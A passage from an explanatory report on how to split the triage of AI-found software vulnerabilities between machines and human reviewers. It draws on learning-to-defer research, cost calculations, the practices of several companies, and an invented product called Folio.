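Machine-learning researchers study a more general version of this problem, called "learning to defer", in which a system learns from past cases when to decide by itself and when to pass a case to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work, in which a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how good the person is, since passing on a hard case doesn't help if the person would do no better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), they trained the classifier and the deferral rule together and took the person's errors into account.

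Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), showed how to learn such a rule from samples of an expert's decisions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring much as this section does, as a fixed amount β for asking the expert, plus α if the expert is wrong. For a reviewer whose only mistakes are missed flaws, β corresponds to *R* and α to *M*.

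Much of this research counts all errors equally, which can lead to the wrong decision for vulnerabilities. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being real. A model that has to guess is right half the time, while a reviewer who misses 10% of real flaws is right 95% of the time. A system that minimises the number of errors would therefore send the finding to the reviewer. At the prices above, however, the team should fix it without review, because the few flaws the reviewer misses cost so much more than unnecessary fixes.

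Alves and colleagues do include unequal costs and a limit on each person's workload. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost. A security team could use it to send permission findings to the person who knows the product's permissions best. In tests on fraud alerts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

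They also warn against training a model only for the cases it won't pass to reviewers. If the reviewers are away, the model has to decide the cases it handles worst.

The nine fraud analysts in those tests were simulated, as experts are in most of this research, because few large public datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases. A security team would also have difficulty learning when its reviewers are wrong, because that requires findings with known correct answers, and the team rarely learns the answer for a finding it has closed.

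### Four splits in use

| Split | Who pays for the checking | Who bears the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every report | The organisation that receives the reports | Users, if the reviewer dismisses a real flaw |
| People see only what the machine passes | The same organisation, for fewer reports | Users, if the machine closes a real flaw |
| People see only disagreements between models | The same organisation, for fewer reports | Users, if both models make the same mistake |
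| Findings go to maintainers unreviewed | The maintainers | Maintainers for false findings, users if a real one gets lost among them |

At Elastic, an engineer decides on every report that HackerOne's AI sends the company. Elastic argues that the accuracy of its own AI therefore "affects efficiency, not safety." That holds only if the engineers reject the AI's bad recommendations, which they may not do if its advice is usually good. Reviewing every report also takes the most time, but it produces the records a team needs to estimate *p*. It is therefore a sensible way to start, even for a team that later wants to automate more.

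In *From AI Findings to Action*, Gibson (2026) argues the opposite, that people can't be the first filter when one scan produces hundreds or thousands of findings. He wants software to score findings, remove duplicates and add context, so people can focus on the hardest cases and on checking automated decisions. Gibson works for Nucleus, which sells a platform for this. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) makes a similar case from experience with MDASH, arguing that a finding without a proof usually just adds to the triage backlog.

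This filtering saves the most time, but its mistakes are the hardest to see. A wrongly closed flaw leaves the software's users exposed, and they don't know that a scanner once found it. In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, maintainers never saw the findings that the researchers discarded. Anyone who uses this split needs the random audits.

No system described here sends people only the disagreements between models, but two come close. Microsoft treats a finding as more credible if a second model can't refute it, and Elastic's system stops when its two reviews disagree. Suppose one finding in five needs action, and two models each dismiss 10% of the real findings and 80% of the false ones. If their errors are unrelated, the findings divide like this:

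| Verdicts | Share of all findings | Share that need action |
|---|---|---|
| Both dismiss | 51% | 0.4% |
| They disagree | 29% | 12% |
| Both accept | 19% | 84% |

With a reviewer who misses 10%, the cost rule gives exactly this split: closing the top group, reviewing the middle one and fixing the bottom one. But if both models make the same errors, 3% of the findings they dismiss need action, and a person should review all the dismissed findings too. The margin is small, because closing the top group without review is right only if the models jointly dismiss less than about 1.4% of real flaws, and they would dismiss 1% even if their errors were unrelated.

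Anthropic's direct reports to maintainers are the clearest case of moving the checking to someone else. The argument for them is speed. VulnCheck calculated that at its spring 2026 pace, Anthropic would have taken about 2.4 years to clear its backlog, and other researchers could find the same flaws in that time. Some maintainers also ask for unsorted findings.

The argument is much weaker for maintainers who haven't asked for direct reports, and Anthropic no longer limits these reports to those who have. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that a human security researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. Most of the reports on its dashboard had no outside review, so this can be accurate only if Anthropic's own staff checked many of them. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a pace with a project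 before sending it large numbers of findings. That limits how much work arrives at once, but the maintainers still have to do it.

A sender who doesn't pay for the review has little reason to close any findings. If *R* is zero for the sender, so is the lower limit in the formula, and even a finding with a 0.1% chance of being real seems worth sending. The maintainer then pays $100 to review it, although its expected value at the prices above is at most $20. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that many of the projects receiving this extra work lack reliable funding.

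GitHub instead makes reporters do some of the checking by requiring a working proof of concept. It also closes reports as "Not Applicable" if they fall into categories it has already ruled out, which can damage the reporter's standing on HackerOne, according to Help Net Security.

The work reporters do before sending a finding seems to matter. In the study by Liu and colleagues, reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, while AI help with writing the report made no such difference. Maintainers still have to check AI-generated reproductions, since they rejected 23.5% of them, compared with 5.1% of others.

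The researchers also submitted 53 reports of their own about bugs that AI had found. They verified each claim first and made a person responsible for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports (70%, compared with 26% in the main dataset) and rejected two, while the other 14 had no clear verdict yet. All 53 reports came from one team of specialists, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

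*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes measuring accepted fixes per maintainer-hour as well as a scanner's true positive rate, which doesn't show how much work the scanner creates for others. A sender who forwarded every finding unchecked would get few accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, even if most of the findings were real.

### Three kinds of flaw

The split should also differ by kind of flaw, because the costs differ. The prices below are invented for Folio, with $20,000 for a missed flaw and a reviewer who misses 10%:

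| | Memory crash | Permission flaw | Outdated dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Cost of a needless fix | $300 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Close unseen below | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.25% |
| Fix unseen above | 4% | 67% | 0.25% |

**Memory crashes** are well suited to being fixed without human review. If a sanitizer stops the real Folio program on a malformed image, the finding is almost certainly a bug, and the fix is often to add a missing size check. Google's ClusterFuzz, which feeds programs unusual inputs until they crash, already files bug reports automatically and can close them when the crashes stop, as Google's *Fixing a bug* explains. For some open-source C or C++ projects, Google now adds an AI-written patch to the report. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, the company's engineers review every patch during the trial period, and projects can opt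 out.

People still have to decide whether a crash is a vulnerability that users need to hear about. In *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), every finding had to crash two builds of the program, and a person had to approve it before disclosure. If a machine fails to produce a crash, the team should keep the finding open unless an analysis like EVIDENT's rules out the error.

**Permission flaws** need human review most. A machine can't determine whether two Folio clients are meant to share invoices, and a needless fix could lock departments of one company out of documents they need. Someone who knows the product should review nearly all of these findings. Each review takes less work once that person has written down which clients may share files.

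People rarely need to review findings about **outdated dependencies**. A dependency is a component that Folio takes from another project, such as its image library. If the library has a known flaw and a newer version fixes it, a program can compare version numbers, install the update and run Folio's tests. Working out whether Folio uses the faulty part of the library would take more work than updating it. A person should step in when the tests fail or the new version changes how the library works.

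Automatic updates are also risky, because attackers can put malicious code into a new version. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes two attacks with self-replicating malicious packages, Shai-Hulud in September 2025 and Miasma in June 2026. If one update in 5,000 contained malicious code and a break-in cost $500,000, each update would add an expected cost of $100. For a routine update, it makes sense to wait a few days so that other people have time to notice a malicious version. If attackers are already using the old flaw, waiting could be riskier than updating, and the person responsible for the clinic's data has to choose between the two risks.
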